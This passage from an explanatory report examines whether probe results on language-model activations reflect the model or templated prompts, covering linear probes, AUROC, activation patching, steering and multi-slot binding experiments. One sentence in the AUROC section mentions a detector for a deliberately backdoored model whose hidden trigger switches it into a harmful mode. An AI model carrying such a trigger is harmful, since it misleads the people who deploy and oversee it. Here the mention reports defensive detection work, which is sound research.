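# Template confounds in probing studies: whether decodable structure reflects the model or the dataset

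## Probes, activations and prompt templates

A language model predicts the next piece of text by computing a large quantity of intermediate numbers, called activations. Probing tests what information these activations carry. A researcher gives the model sentences with known properties, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to recover the properties from them. If the probe succeeds, the researcher often concludes that the model represents those properties. Many studies generate their sentences from a few fixed patterns, or templates. Templates keep the experiments tidy, but they can also make a probe succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, or hide structure that the model does have. A template confound is a property of the prompts that has either effect.

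### Tokens, layers and activations

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Alice is tall." makes four tokens in the prompts that Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, used to study how models keep track of several people at once. The model first gives each token a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 4,096 in a mid-sized model like Llama 2 7B. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic, each layer adds to what is already there:

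$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the set of vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after the attention step adds its output. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. A token's activation at a layer is its vector at that point, which a probe takes as input.

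The activation at the full stop in "Alice is tall." can carry information about both Alice and tallness because attention moves information between positions. In GPT-type models, attention only reaches backwards, so the activation at "Alice" cannot contain the trait that comes after it. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the original word's vector remains a term in the sum at every depth, though later layers may cancel it out.

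### The linear probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for studying what individual layers of a network contribute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the usual form as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

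where $h$ is one activation. If there are $k$ possible labels, $A$ is a table of weights with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b$ is a list of $k$ constants. Each row of $A$ is a direction in activation space. Multiplying it with $h$ gives a score for one label, which is high when the activation points that way, and the softmax turns the $k$ scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probe's answer is the label with the highest probability. With only two labels all this reduces to a single direction $w$ and a flat boundary, and the answer depends on which side of the boundary the activation falls.

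Training starts with arbitrary values for $A$ and $b$ and adjusts them in small steps to lower the average penalty across the examples. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a more flexible classifier might work out the property itself from other information in the activation, and they want to know whether the model has already done so. A simple probe is often almost as accurate. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the earlier language model ELMo. A linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly, and a probe with a hidden layer tagged 97.3 percent correctly.

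Even a linear probe has a lot of freedom, though. With 20 labels and 4,096 dimensions it has 81,940 adjustable numbers. A probe of that size can nearly always fit a few hundred activations perfectly, even if someone assigns the labels by lottery. A good score on the training examples is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and researchers set aside a test set that the probe never sees in training. (Many also keep a third portion, the development set, for choosing settings such as which layer to read.)

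The split between training and test data also matters. For their main probing experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts and took 32 activations from each. They used 80 percent of the prompts for training and the other 20 percent for testing, so no prompt contributed to both sets. Activations from the same prompt share a story, so dividing them between the sets could have inflated the accuracy. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset about cities, people and objects, provides one split that holds out whole entities and another that holds out whole templates.

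### Accuracy, chance and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly, and it should be reported with the chance level. With $k$ equally common labels, random guessing scores $1/k$, which is 50 percent for true versus false and 5 percent for twenty traits. The baseline is higher when the labels are uneven. If 90 percent of the statements in a test set are true, a probe that ignores its input and always answers "true" scores 90 percent.

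*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained to tell true statements from false ones. Using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, it reached 94 percent accuracy on test statements. That is a strong result for an even mix of true and false statements, but it would be a modest one for the lopsided set above.

For yes-or-no properties many studies report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Its meaning is simpler than its name. Draw one positive and one negative example at random; AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the positive one the higher score, with ties counting as half:

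$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative examples score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive example scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, however rare the positives are.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can diverge from accuracy. If every positive scores 0.3 and every negative 0.2, the AUROC is 1, yet a probe with a threshold of 0.5 misses every positive. This can easily happen when a probe is applied to prompts unlike those it was trained on, because all its scores may shift together. In practice, Barez and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.99 for a simple linear detector that identified when a hidden trigger had switched a deliberately sabotaged model into its harmful mode.

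From here on, we call a property decodable when a probe predicts it from activations better than a stated baseline on prompts outside the probe's training set. A property can be decodable even if the model does not use the information the probe reads.

### What a template is

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) popularised templates for testing the behaviour of language software. One template is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.", with a word list for each blank: "didn't" or "can't say I", "love" or "like", "food" or "flight". The paper's tool, CheckList, fills in every combination.

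Formally, a template with $m$ blanks is a function from word lists to prompts:

$$T: W_1 \times W_2 \times \dots \times W_m \to \text{prompts}$$

Filling the template $T$, "[name] is [trait].", with every pairing of 20 names and 20 traits gives $20 \times 20 = 400$ sentences. For example, $T(\text{Alice}, \text{tall})$ is "Alice is tall." and $T(\text{Bob}, \text{tall})$ is "Bob is tall." Each trait occurs in 20 sentences, once with each name.

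Bogdan and Lindsey's shorter prompts work this way. Each prompt describes six characters, one per sentence, using names and traits from lists of 20 single-token words each. If no name or trait repeats within a prompt, these lists allow about 780 trillion different prompts, but every prompt draws on the same 40 words and links each name to its trait with "is".

The scheme assumes that any filler fits with any other, which is mostly true in English. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) points out that this assumption fails in languages with richer word forms, where the parts of a sentence have to agree with one another and a plain string with blanks cannot ensure agreement.

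### Why researchers use them

The most obvious advantage of templates is that nobody has to read and annotate the sentences to label them. Whoever filled the blank with "tall" already knows that the sentence is about someone tall. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for tracing computations inside models, automates the whole process. The user writes a template whose blanks name the columns of a data table, and the software fills it row by row and computes the labels.

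Templates also align tokens across prompts. If every name and trait is a single token, the trait is always the third token, and a researcher can collect "the activation at the trait" from thousands of prompts without searching for it. Methods that compare two prompts position by position depend on this alignment. CircuitKIT by default discards any pair whose token counts differ, since subtracting activations at mismatched positions would produce a spurious signal. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models handle real and invented drug names, kept only the sets in which all four versions of a prompt had the same number of tokens, which left 168 sets.

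Examples of ordinary text rarely line up this well. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) partly solves this by marking stretches of text by their role, so that "Black Plague" in one sentence corresponds to "war" in another. The examples must still share a similar overall structure.

Researchers also use templates because they produce matched pairs, prompts that differ in only one chosen respect. Experiments that intervene inside the model need these pairs, and two intervention techniques come up repeatedly in this report.

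Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third processes the corrupted prompt again, but with the activation of one component replaced by the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" where it had answered "Rome", that component matters for the answer. A common measure takes the difference $D$ between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome" in each run and computes

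$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean answer. The choice of pair decides what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in": patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates the parts that track the language.

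Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may be a row of weights from a trained probe, or the average activation over prompts with a property minus the average over prompts without it. Bogdan and Lindsey averaged activations over 1,000 templated lists to get one vector per trait, then subtracted one trait's vector and added another's to see whether the model's answers changed. They scaled the change down to a tenth of its size because larger changes disrupted the model. They also steered in the opposite direction and reported the difference between the two effects, since almost any added vector does some general damage. Subtracting averages cancels whatever the prompts have in common, but anything that varies with the trait stays in the vector.

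### What they give up

The drawback of a template is that every prompt shares its wording, order and usually its length. In the 400 sentences, the trait always comes between "is" and a full stop, so they can't be used to test whether a probe that recognises "Alice is tall." would also recognise "Alice has to duck under doorways."

The limited variety of templated sentences matters more in probing than in the behavioural tests for which Ribeiro and colleagues built CheckList. Those tests use the sentences only to examine a finished system, and a narrow set may miss some of its faults. A probing study also trains its classifier on the sentences, so the probe can learn any regularity in the template that helps predict the label.

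Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) give direct evidence in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a model's processing can depend on the template. They took 1,000 sentences that all tested the same skill, matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, and traced which internal connections of GPT-2 small mattered most for each one. The sentences fell into two groups according to their template, and the connections that mattered for one group barely overlapped with those for the other. They studied connections, not probes, so this doesn't show that any particular probing result is wrong. But assuming that a finding from one template describes how the model handles the task in general is risky. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly say that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts tested.

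Suppose a researcher trains a probe on activations at the full stop in 320 of the 400 "[name] is [trait]." sentences, and it correctly predicts the trait in all 80 of the others. The model may have represented that Alice in particular is tall, or it may only have carried the word "tall" forward by one token. Because each sentence mentions one person and the same few words are used throughout, either would give a perfect score, so the researcher can't tell from the score which one happened.

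## What it means for structure to belong to the model or to the dataset

A researcher who moves from a perfect score on "[name] is [trait]." to the claim that the model represents Alice's height relies on an argument with four premises. Papers seldom write it out in full:

1. A probe predicts the label on prompts it did not see in training.
2. Nothing else in those prompts predicts the label.
3. The probe did not learn the label by itself.
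4. The prompts fairly represent the texts the claim is about.

Therefore, the model represents the property.

The first premise is the measurement, and a test set is enough to verify it. The other three are assumptions about the experiment, and any of them can be false even when the probe scores 100 percent.

### How the argument fails

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a character is lying. They write the lies as "[name] looked away and said that [statement]" and the honest reports as "[name] looked up and said that [statement]". A probe can then separate the lies from the honest reports by reading only "away" or "up". Testing on held-out prompts doesn't expose this, because they follow the same two templates. Premise 2 is false here because the cue and the label agree on every training example (perfect aliasing), so the data can't be used to tell which one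 the probe reads.

Taken literally, premise 2 is never true. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so whatever a probe finds about this particular prompt was already there in some form. The useful version of the premise is that nothing *simple* in the prompt predicts the label as well as the activations do, and the researcher has to say what counts as simple. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into arithmetic for probes that predict a number. Such probes usually report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that their predictions explain: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Garg's "floor" is the best $R^2$ attainable from a declared set of simple inputs, and the "ceiling" is the best attainable from the whole input. The probe's score becomes

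$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated scientific studies, then probed them for the total weight the studies should receive. When the simulated data changed, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop reflected the dataset rather than a breakdown in the model's representation, because the new data contained less information about the answer. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

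An example for premise 3 is a probe for whether the sum of two numbers in a prompt is even. Suppose the activation encodes whether each number is odd or even, but the model has never combined the two. A linear probe can't work out the answer from those two facts, but a probe with one small hidden layer can, so it would score 100 percent by doing the arithmetic itself. A probe can also supply the answer by memorising, which researchers test for by training probes on random labels.

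Premise 4 can fail even when the first three hold. Suppose a linear probe can decode who has the key from prompts like "Anna has the key. Ben has the map.", with names and objects shuffled so that no single word or position reveals the answer. Suppose also that the model really does link each object to its owner in these prompts. The researcher concludes that the model represents who has what. But the model might do this only for short lists of owners, and fail to do it in sentences like "The key Anna had lent Ben was back in her pocket by noon." The conclusion would then hold only for the lists, although the claim was about ordinary prose.

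### What a claim of use needs

None of the four premises mentions the model's output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method: the researcher trains the model and the probe in separate steps, and the probe's score doesn't reveal whether the model's predictions depend on what the probe found. A claim of use therefore needs a fifth premise:

5. Altering this information inside the model changes the output in the way the property predicts.

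*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models can encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't need them. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) carefully distinguishes between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out Manhattan intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988, against about 0.5 for an untrained copy of the network. The paper states that this result doesn't show that the model uses the spatial structure, and relies on a separate experiment for evidence of use.

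Some philosophers would make the fifth premise part of the definition of "represents". In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A probe tests only the first condition. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but to someone who uses the map only to navigate, it represents only the streets.

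Yetman doesn't insist that all four conditions are necessary, so a researcher may still use "represents" in a weaker sense. In the argument above, the word can only mean that the model's own processing has made the property available in its activations.

### Three things called "the dataset"

When critics say that a probing result "comes from the dataset", they may mean the data that trained the model, the prompts used to train and test the probe, or the labels on those prompts. Belinkov's formal account separates the first of these from the other two.

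The *probing prompts* are the texts that the researcher feeds to the model. In the invented lying experiment, they explain the whole result.

The *labels* are the answers the probe learns to give, and choosing them includes deciding which examples count as negative. That decision can produce a finding without any change to the prompts. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) discusses an example from Tagliabue and colleagues' work on a "pain direction" in language models. They took the average activation over sentences about pain and subtracted the average over a pool of comparison sentences. The resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a fear direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), which suggested that the models separate pain from fear. But the comparison pool included sentences about fear, so the subtraction itself had made the two directions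 less similar. When Tagliabue and colleagues used a neutral baseline instead, the cosine rose to 0.58.

The *training corpus* is the text from which the model learned its weights. Showing that a structure came from the corpus explains why the model has it, which assumes that the model does have it. Prompts and labels are different because a researcher can change them without changing the model. If the finding then disappears, it was not about the model. The same test can't be run on the corpus, because retraining on a different corpus produces a different model.

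### The circle of months

This distinction settles how to interpret a result that seems to show the structure is all in the data. Several groups had found that language models' activations for the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, and that a linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from the activation at its name. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both findings from word counts. Its proofs concern word embeddings, which are older, simpler models that give each word one fixed vector, learned only from which words appear near each other.

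The derivation starts from a table with a row and a column for every word. Let $P_{ij}$ be the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. The entry for the pair is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

which is zero if the two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often. Earlier work had shown that training a word embedding model approximately amounts to finding this table's strongest patterns, its leading eigenvectors. A word's value in each pattern, suitably scaled, is one coordinate of its vector.

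Karkada and colleagues then assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January goes with February about as strongly as June goes with July. The block of the table for the twelve months then has a special form: each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such block are waves, so month number $m$ gets the coordinates

$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; \dots\right)$$

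The first two coordinates place each month 30 degrees further round a circle than the month before. The remaining coordinates are faster waves, which are weaker because co-occurrence fades smoothly with distance in time. A plot of the two strongest components therefore shows a circle.

The same waves explain why a linear probe can read positions on a map. If co-occurrence depends on distance, the components of place-name representations vary as waves across the map, with the slowest waves in the leading components. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these components, and a weighted sum of enough waves approximates latitude. For places on a regular grid, Karkada and colleagues prove that some linear probe has a squared error that shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of components it reads and $D$ is the number of dimensions, two for a map. Real places don't sit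 on a grid, so they also checked the 48 contiguous US states numerically and found the same slow waves.

The obvious objection is that the circle might only repeat the month-to-month counts that went into it. To test this, they took the table for the 25,000 commonest words in English Wikipedia and set every entry between two months to zero, as though months met only by chance. This stands in for removing all sentences that mention two months. The embeddings, with 1,000 dimensions, still placed the months on a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when finding the plane of the circle, because of its other meaning.)

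The circle survives the deletion of month pairs because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" often appears near "December", and "beach" near "August", so many other entries in the table also reflect the calendar. The months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle, but the months and a set of number words were not. In the paper's mathematical model, the seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, while deleting the month pairs changes only $12 \times 12 = 144$ entries.

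This experiment edited a table of counts, and nobody retrained a large language model on Wikipedia without those sentences. The evidence for large language models is that the activations of one of them, Gemma 2 2B, match the predicted shapes. Each category had one prompt pattern, such as "The month of the year is January". Wording that is the same for all twelve months can't arrange them in a circle, but with only one pattern tested, we don't know whether the circle appears in other sentences. The prompts also affected the activations. The strongest component for US states picked out names with two tokens, like New York, and Karkada and colleagues omitted it from their comparison.

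*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof from shifts along a line or circle to any group of symmetries. If a group of rearrangements leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, that group determines which shapes the embeddings can take. The paper tests this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up by the same interval, or turning major chords into minor ones by inversion, left the statistics roughly unchanged. The table averaged over these operations still explained 82 percent of the variation in the original. The theory predicts that major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, and the embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98.

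Storan and colleagues also reanalysed language models' activations for 188 stars and constellations. If co-occurrence depends on angular distance in the sky, the components should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere, and in five of seven models they appeared in the predicted order. This is weaker support than the chords give, because the theorems cover only word embeddings and because Storan and colleagues, without access to the models' training text, used the similarity between activations as a stand-in for co-occurrence. For months, chords and stars, the symmetry in the training corpus is a cause of what the model has learned, so finding it there is no reason to deny that the model has learned it.

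The corpus explanation does cast doubt on a stronger claim, that language models build something like a map of the world. Barenholtz compared Llama-2-7B with averaged word embeddings on nearly 40,000 place names. The word embeddings predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, and Llama reached 0.87. Most of Llama's advantage came from putting places in the right country. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position.

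Associations between words may therefore account for much of what the probe decodes. But the word embeddings also come from a trained model, and finding location in them doesn't mean it is absent from Llama. How much premise 2 requires depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the activations carry location, a place name's associations are part of how the model carries it. But they are a rival explanation to the model having a map, and a researcher who claims it has one must rule them out with better evidence, such as correct ordering of places within a country.

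### When the model has learned the template

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a template effect as an artefact of the prompts when the model has learned it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses "template" in a related sense, to mean a sequence of parts of speech. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence.

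They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 sentences, each linking two names. Each type of relation, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern, with deliberately neutral wording such as "is associated with". The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed sentences in the familiar pattern with 0.94 accuracy. Replacing key words with their opposites lowered accuracy only to 0.93, but putting the same names into another subject area's pattern lowered it to 0.40. Simple memory for pairs of names can't explain that drop, because the names hadn't changed. The pattern wasn't sufficient either, since accuracy was only 0.13 with random words of the right parts of speech. The Paris example is therefore the most extreme form of the effect.

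Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in models they had not trained. On a sentiment classification task, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.69 to 0.36 when reworded prompts used a pattern it had handled less well. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that the model was trained on the instruction data they took the patterns from.

These experiments measured answers and did not use a probe, but they are still relevant to probing. Suppose a probe for "this text is about geography" turns out to respond to sentence pattern. The usual objection is that the probe may have learned the link between pattern and topic from the researcher's prompts. Another possibility is that the model learned that link from its training corpus and moved the activation towards geography before the probe read it.

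To tell whether the link between sentence pattern and topic comes from the model or the dataset, a researcher could train the probe on sentences in unrelated patterns, then give it the same cooking question in the geography pattern and in a neutral one. The probe can't have learned the link from those training sentences, so if its geography score is reliably higher for the geography pattern, the link probably comes from the model.

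### What a successful linear probe leaves open

Premises 1 and 2 can also hold when the model has learned little. An activation with thousands of dimensions may contain so many functions of the input that some weighted sum of them matches almost any label. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. With enough random features, a linear probe can recover any reasonably smooth property of the input, so high accuracy is not sufficient. In their simulation, an untrained network reached an $R^2$ close to 1 with about 100 features. High accuracy is not necessary either, because a model can pack more properties into its activations than they have dimensions, and a linear probe may then fail to read a property that the model does encode linearly.

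They suggest predicting the activation from the properties as well as the properties from the activation. For example, an activation might have 1,000 dimensions of equal variance, two of which hold an object's position while the other 998 vary independently of it. A probe would recover the position perfectly, giving a forward $R^2$ of 1, but the position would explain only $2/1000$ of the activation's variance, giving a reverse $R^2$ of 0.002. Their two other tests check whether the activation's main directions of variation follow the property, and whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

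Probes on DINOv3, a trained image model, predicted the positions of objects in artificial scenes with an average $R^2$ of 0.88. Predicting the activations from the positions gave an $R^2$ of only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. Using a second way of reading the activations, Kutluozen and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 when they redrew the same scenes in another visual style. Training had added real structure, but position explained well under half of the variation in the activations.

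All of this comes from vision models. In a language model, a low reverse score would be weak evidence against a finding, because when a model represents thousands of properties, each can account for only a small share of its variance. The test across conditions applies more naturally to language models, since changing the visual style while keeping the positions is much like changing a prompt's wording while keeping its meaning.

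### A working definition

A finding belongs to the model, over a stated range of prompts, if it still holds when everything in those prompts except the claimed property changes. For a probing result, this means that the same probe, without retraining, still predicts the label better than the stated baseline. The probe's prediction should also change when the property does.

For Alice, the researcher would keep her tall while changing the names, the sentence order, the number of other people and the word "tall" itself. If the probe still picks out Alice and not Bob when the text says she ducks under doorways instead of calling her tall, the finding belongs to the model across the variations tested. If the probe works only when the word "tall" comes just before the full stop, the result may still support the narrower finding that the activation at the full stop carries the previous word.

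The definition covers only prompts, so the circle of months can still belong to the model if it came from the training corpus. Testing the circle requires varying the sentences around the months, so a single sentence pattern isn't enough. In the case Shaib and colleagues describe, the claimed property is the link between a sentence pattern and a subject, so the test keeps the pattern fixed and changes the names and words.

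No experiment can vary everything, and some features are hard to vary separately. For example, adding detail to a description of a person also makes the prompt longer. Researchers can list what they varied and what they kept fixed, and claim the finding only for the range of prompts that the list covers.

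## Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

Decodable structure can belong to the model, in the sense just defined, without affecting its answers. Bogdan and Lindsey studied Qwen3-32B, a language model with 64 layers. They used probes and then interventions to test whether the activation at a single token can hold the traits of more than one person, and whether the model uses those traits.

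### Eight characters and fifteen traits

In each of their 10,000 probing prompts, a user asks for an opinion on eight story characters. Every character has one of 15 traits, such as brave, calm or organized, and a four-sentence description, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, that implies it. George, for example, collects smooth stones from riverbeds and rolls them between his fingers during meetings. Because the trait is implied across several sentences, a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word before the full stop, as it could with "Alice is tall."

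Bogdan and Lindsey recorded the layer-45 activation at the full stop of each sentence. From each activation, they tried to read the trait of the character being described and the traits of all earlier characters. If George comes first and Mark second, the probe has to predict both traits from the full stops in Mark's description. Each activation therefore gives one labelled example for each character introduced so far, which makes $4 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) = 144$ examples per prompt.

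### The multi-slot probe

An ordinary linear probe gives one answer per activation, so it can't name George's trait and Mark's from the same full stop. Bogdan and Lindsey built a probe from $K$ linear classifiers, which all characters share, and one router per character, which decides how much weight each classifier gets. To predict the trait of character $e$ from the activation $h_t$ at token $t$, the probe first computes the routing weights:

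$$\alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t)$$

These are $K$ numbers that sum to one. Each classifier $k$ then gives every trait a score:

$$z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t$$

Finally the probe adds up the scores, weighted by the routing, and turns the totals into probabilities:

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big)$$

At a full stop in Mark's description, Mark's router might put nearly all its weight on classifier 1 and George's router on classifier 2. Both classifiers take the same activation as input but use different directions, so their outputs can differ.

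Training adjusts the classifiers and routers together to lower the total penalty over all the examples, and nobody assigns a classifier to a role. But if the model stores "the current character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" along different directions, the probe performs best when each has its own classifier. Bogdan and Lindsey call these separate sets of directions slots.

With one slot, the probe predicted 29.7 percent of the traits correctly on held-out prompts. Accuracy rose to 47.0 percent with two slots, 54.2 percent with three and 56.3 percent with four. Further slots added little, and the main analysis uses four. Guessing among 15 equally common traits would be correct 6.7 percent of the time.

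Of the 144 examples per prompt, 32 are questions about the character being described and 28 are about the one just before. A probe that got the current character right and guessed the rest would score about 27 percent. If it also got the previous character right, it would score about 46 percent. The measured scores for one and two slots are close to these two values.

The routing weights support the same conclusion. One classifier consistently handled the current character, whatever its position in the list, and another handled the previous one. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait could still be decoded far into the prompt.

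The probes for the current-entity and prior-entity slots use different directions, and their weights had a correlation of only 0.11. One slot could still be a rotated copy of the other, with the same arrangement of traits in different directions. To check this, Bogdan and Lindsey measured how similar each pair of traits was within each slot, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A pure rotation would give a correlation of 1, and they found 0.34. Noise in training also lowers such correlations, so both figures would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between two probes trained for the same slot on different prompts.

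The routers and shared classifiers might have produced the pattern, so Bogdan and Lindsey also trained a separate linear probe for every combination of full stop and character. Overall accuracy was lower, at 50.3 percent, probably because each probe learned from a single position while the shared classifiers pooled data from all positions. But the pattern was the same, with high accuracy for the current character, good accuracy for the previous one, and a persistent trace of the first.

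The result also holds in more than one model and prompt layout. Going from one slot to two raised accuracy from 29.7 to 46.6 percent in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and from 28.7 to 44.1 percent in the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In another set of prompts, where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the same two slots appeared, along with a third for earlier characters described by the same speaker. Having the user and assistant describe themselves in the first person made no clear difference.

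These variants make it unlikely that the two main slots depend on one layout, although the structure weakens when a single turn describes several characters. Some description texts may still have appeared in both the training and test prompts, because the split only kept whole prompts apart.

### Four questions about the same list

For the interventions, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to their shorter prompts, which list sentences like "Alice is tall." They ran 200 trials for each of four questions and wrote the start of the assistant's reply themselves so that the next token had to be the answer.

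Suppose the list is Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Elaine, and the question is who came after Alice. The answer is Bob. In a second prompt, the sentences about Alice and Carol are swapped, so the answer is David. Bogdan and Lindsey copied activations from the second prompt into the first, but only at the sentences about Bob and David. Those sentences have the same words at the same positions in both prompts, so copying the activations can only change the information they carry about the rest of the list, such as who came just before. The model's answer moved from Bob towards David.

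They also copied parts of the activations separately. In attention, a token's key determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and its value is the information they receive from it. Copying only the keys had a larger effect than copying only the values. This suggests that the model finds the answer by searching for tokens marked "the previous character was Alice".

The next question was whether any neighbouring characters have opposite traits. Activations from a prompt with a conflict might encode the model's detection of the conflict as well as the trait, so Bogdan and Lindsey used steering instead of patching. For example, when Alice was tall and Bob was cool, they subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" at Bob's trait and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the other way made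 it less likely. The effect appeared when they changed the input to the MLP layers but not when they changed keys and values, so the model seems to compare the traits inside the MLPs at Bob's tokens.

The other two questions gave the opposite result. For "is anyone tall?", the source prompt said that Alice was tall and the target prompt that she was funny. Copying the activations from Alice's sentence pushed the model towards "yes", but copying those from Bob's sentence, where a prior-entity slot would record that Alice was tall, had almost no effect. When the model had to name the tall character, the source prompt had Alice's and Carol's traits swapped. Copying the activations from their sentences changed the name the model gave, but copying those from the sentences after them did not.

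Whether the model uses the previous character's information depends on the task. It does for questions about order and conflict, but apparently not for finding a trait or its owner, so a claim of use has to specify which question the model was answering. Harding proposed including the task in the definition of representation, so that a system represents something *for a task*. Yetman objects that such attributions are less general and therefore explain less. The slot results don't require Harding's stronger definition, because a researcher can say that the activation carries Alice's trait and specify a task only when claiming that the model uses it.

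The two negative results aren't equally strong. For "is anyone tall?", a single record of a tall person anywhere should push the answer towards "yes", so a model that read the prior-entity slot should have responded. For the name question, Alice's own tokens still carried her original trait. The model may use those tokens when they carry the trait and use the copy only as a backup. Testing this would require removing the trait from Alice's own tokens too.

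Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences that push a model to store two facts at one token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance when asked who prepares or consumes what. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly handled these sentences, and most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. A model could reach 75 percent by storing one fact per object and guessing the other, so scores up to that level don't show success. The failures are consistent with the prior-entity slot having limited uses, but the test measured only answers, so it can't show that the slot caused them.

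### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

A model that finds Alice's trait at Alice's own tokens doesn't need the copy. Sometimes, though, a probe recovers the correct answer to a question that the model gets wrong. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured how often this happens in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

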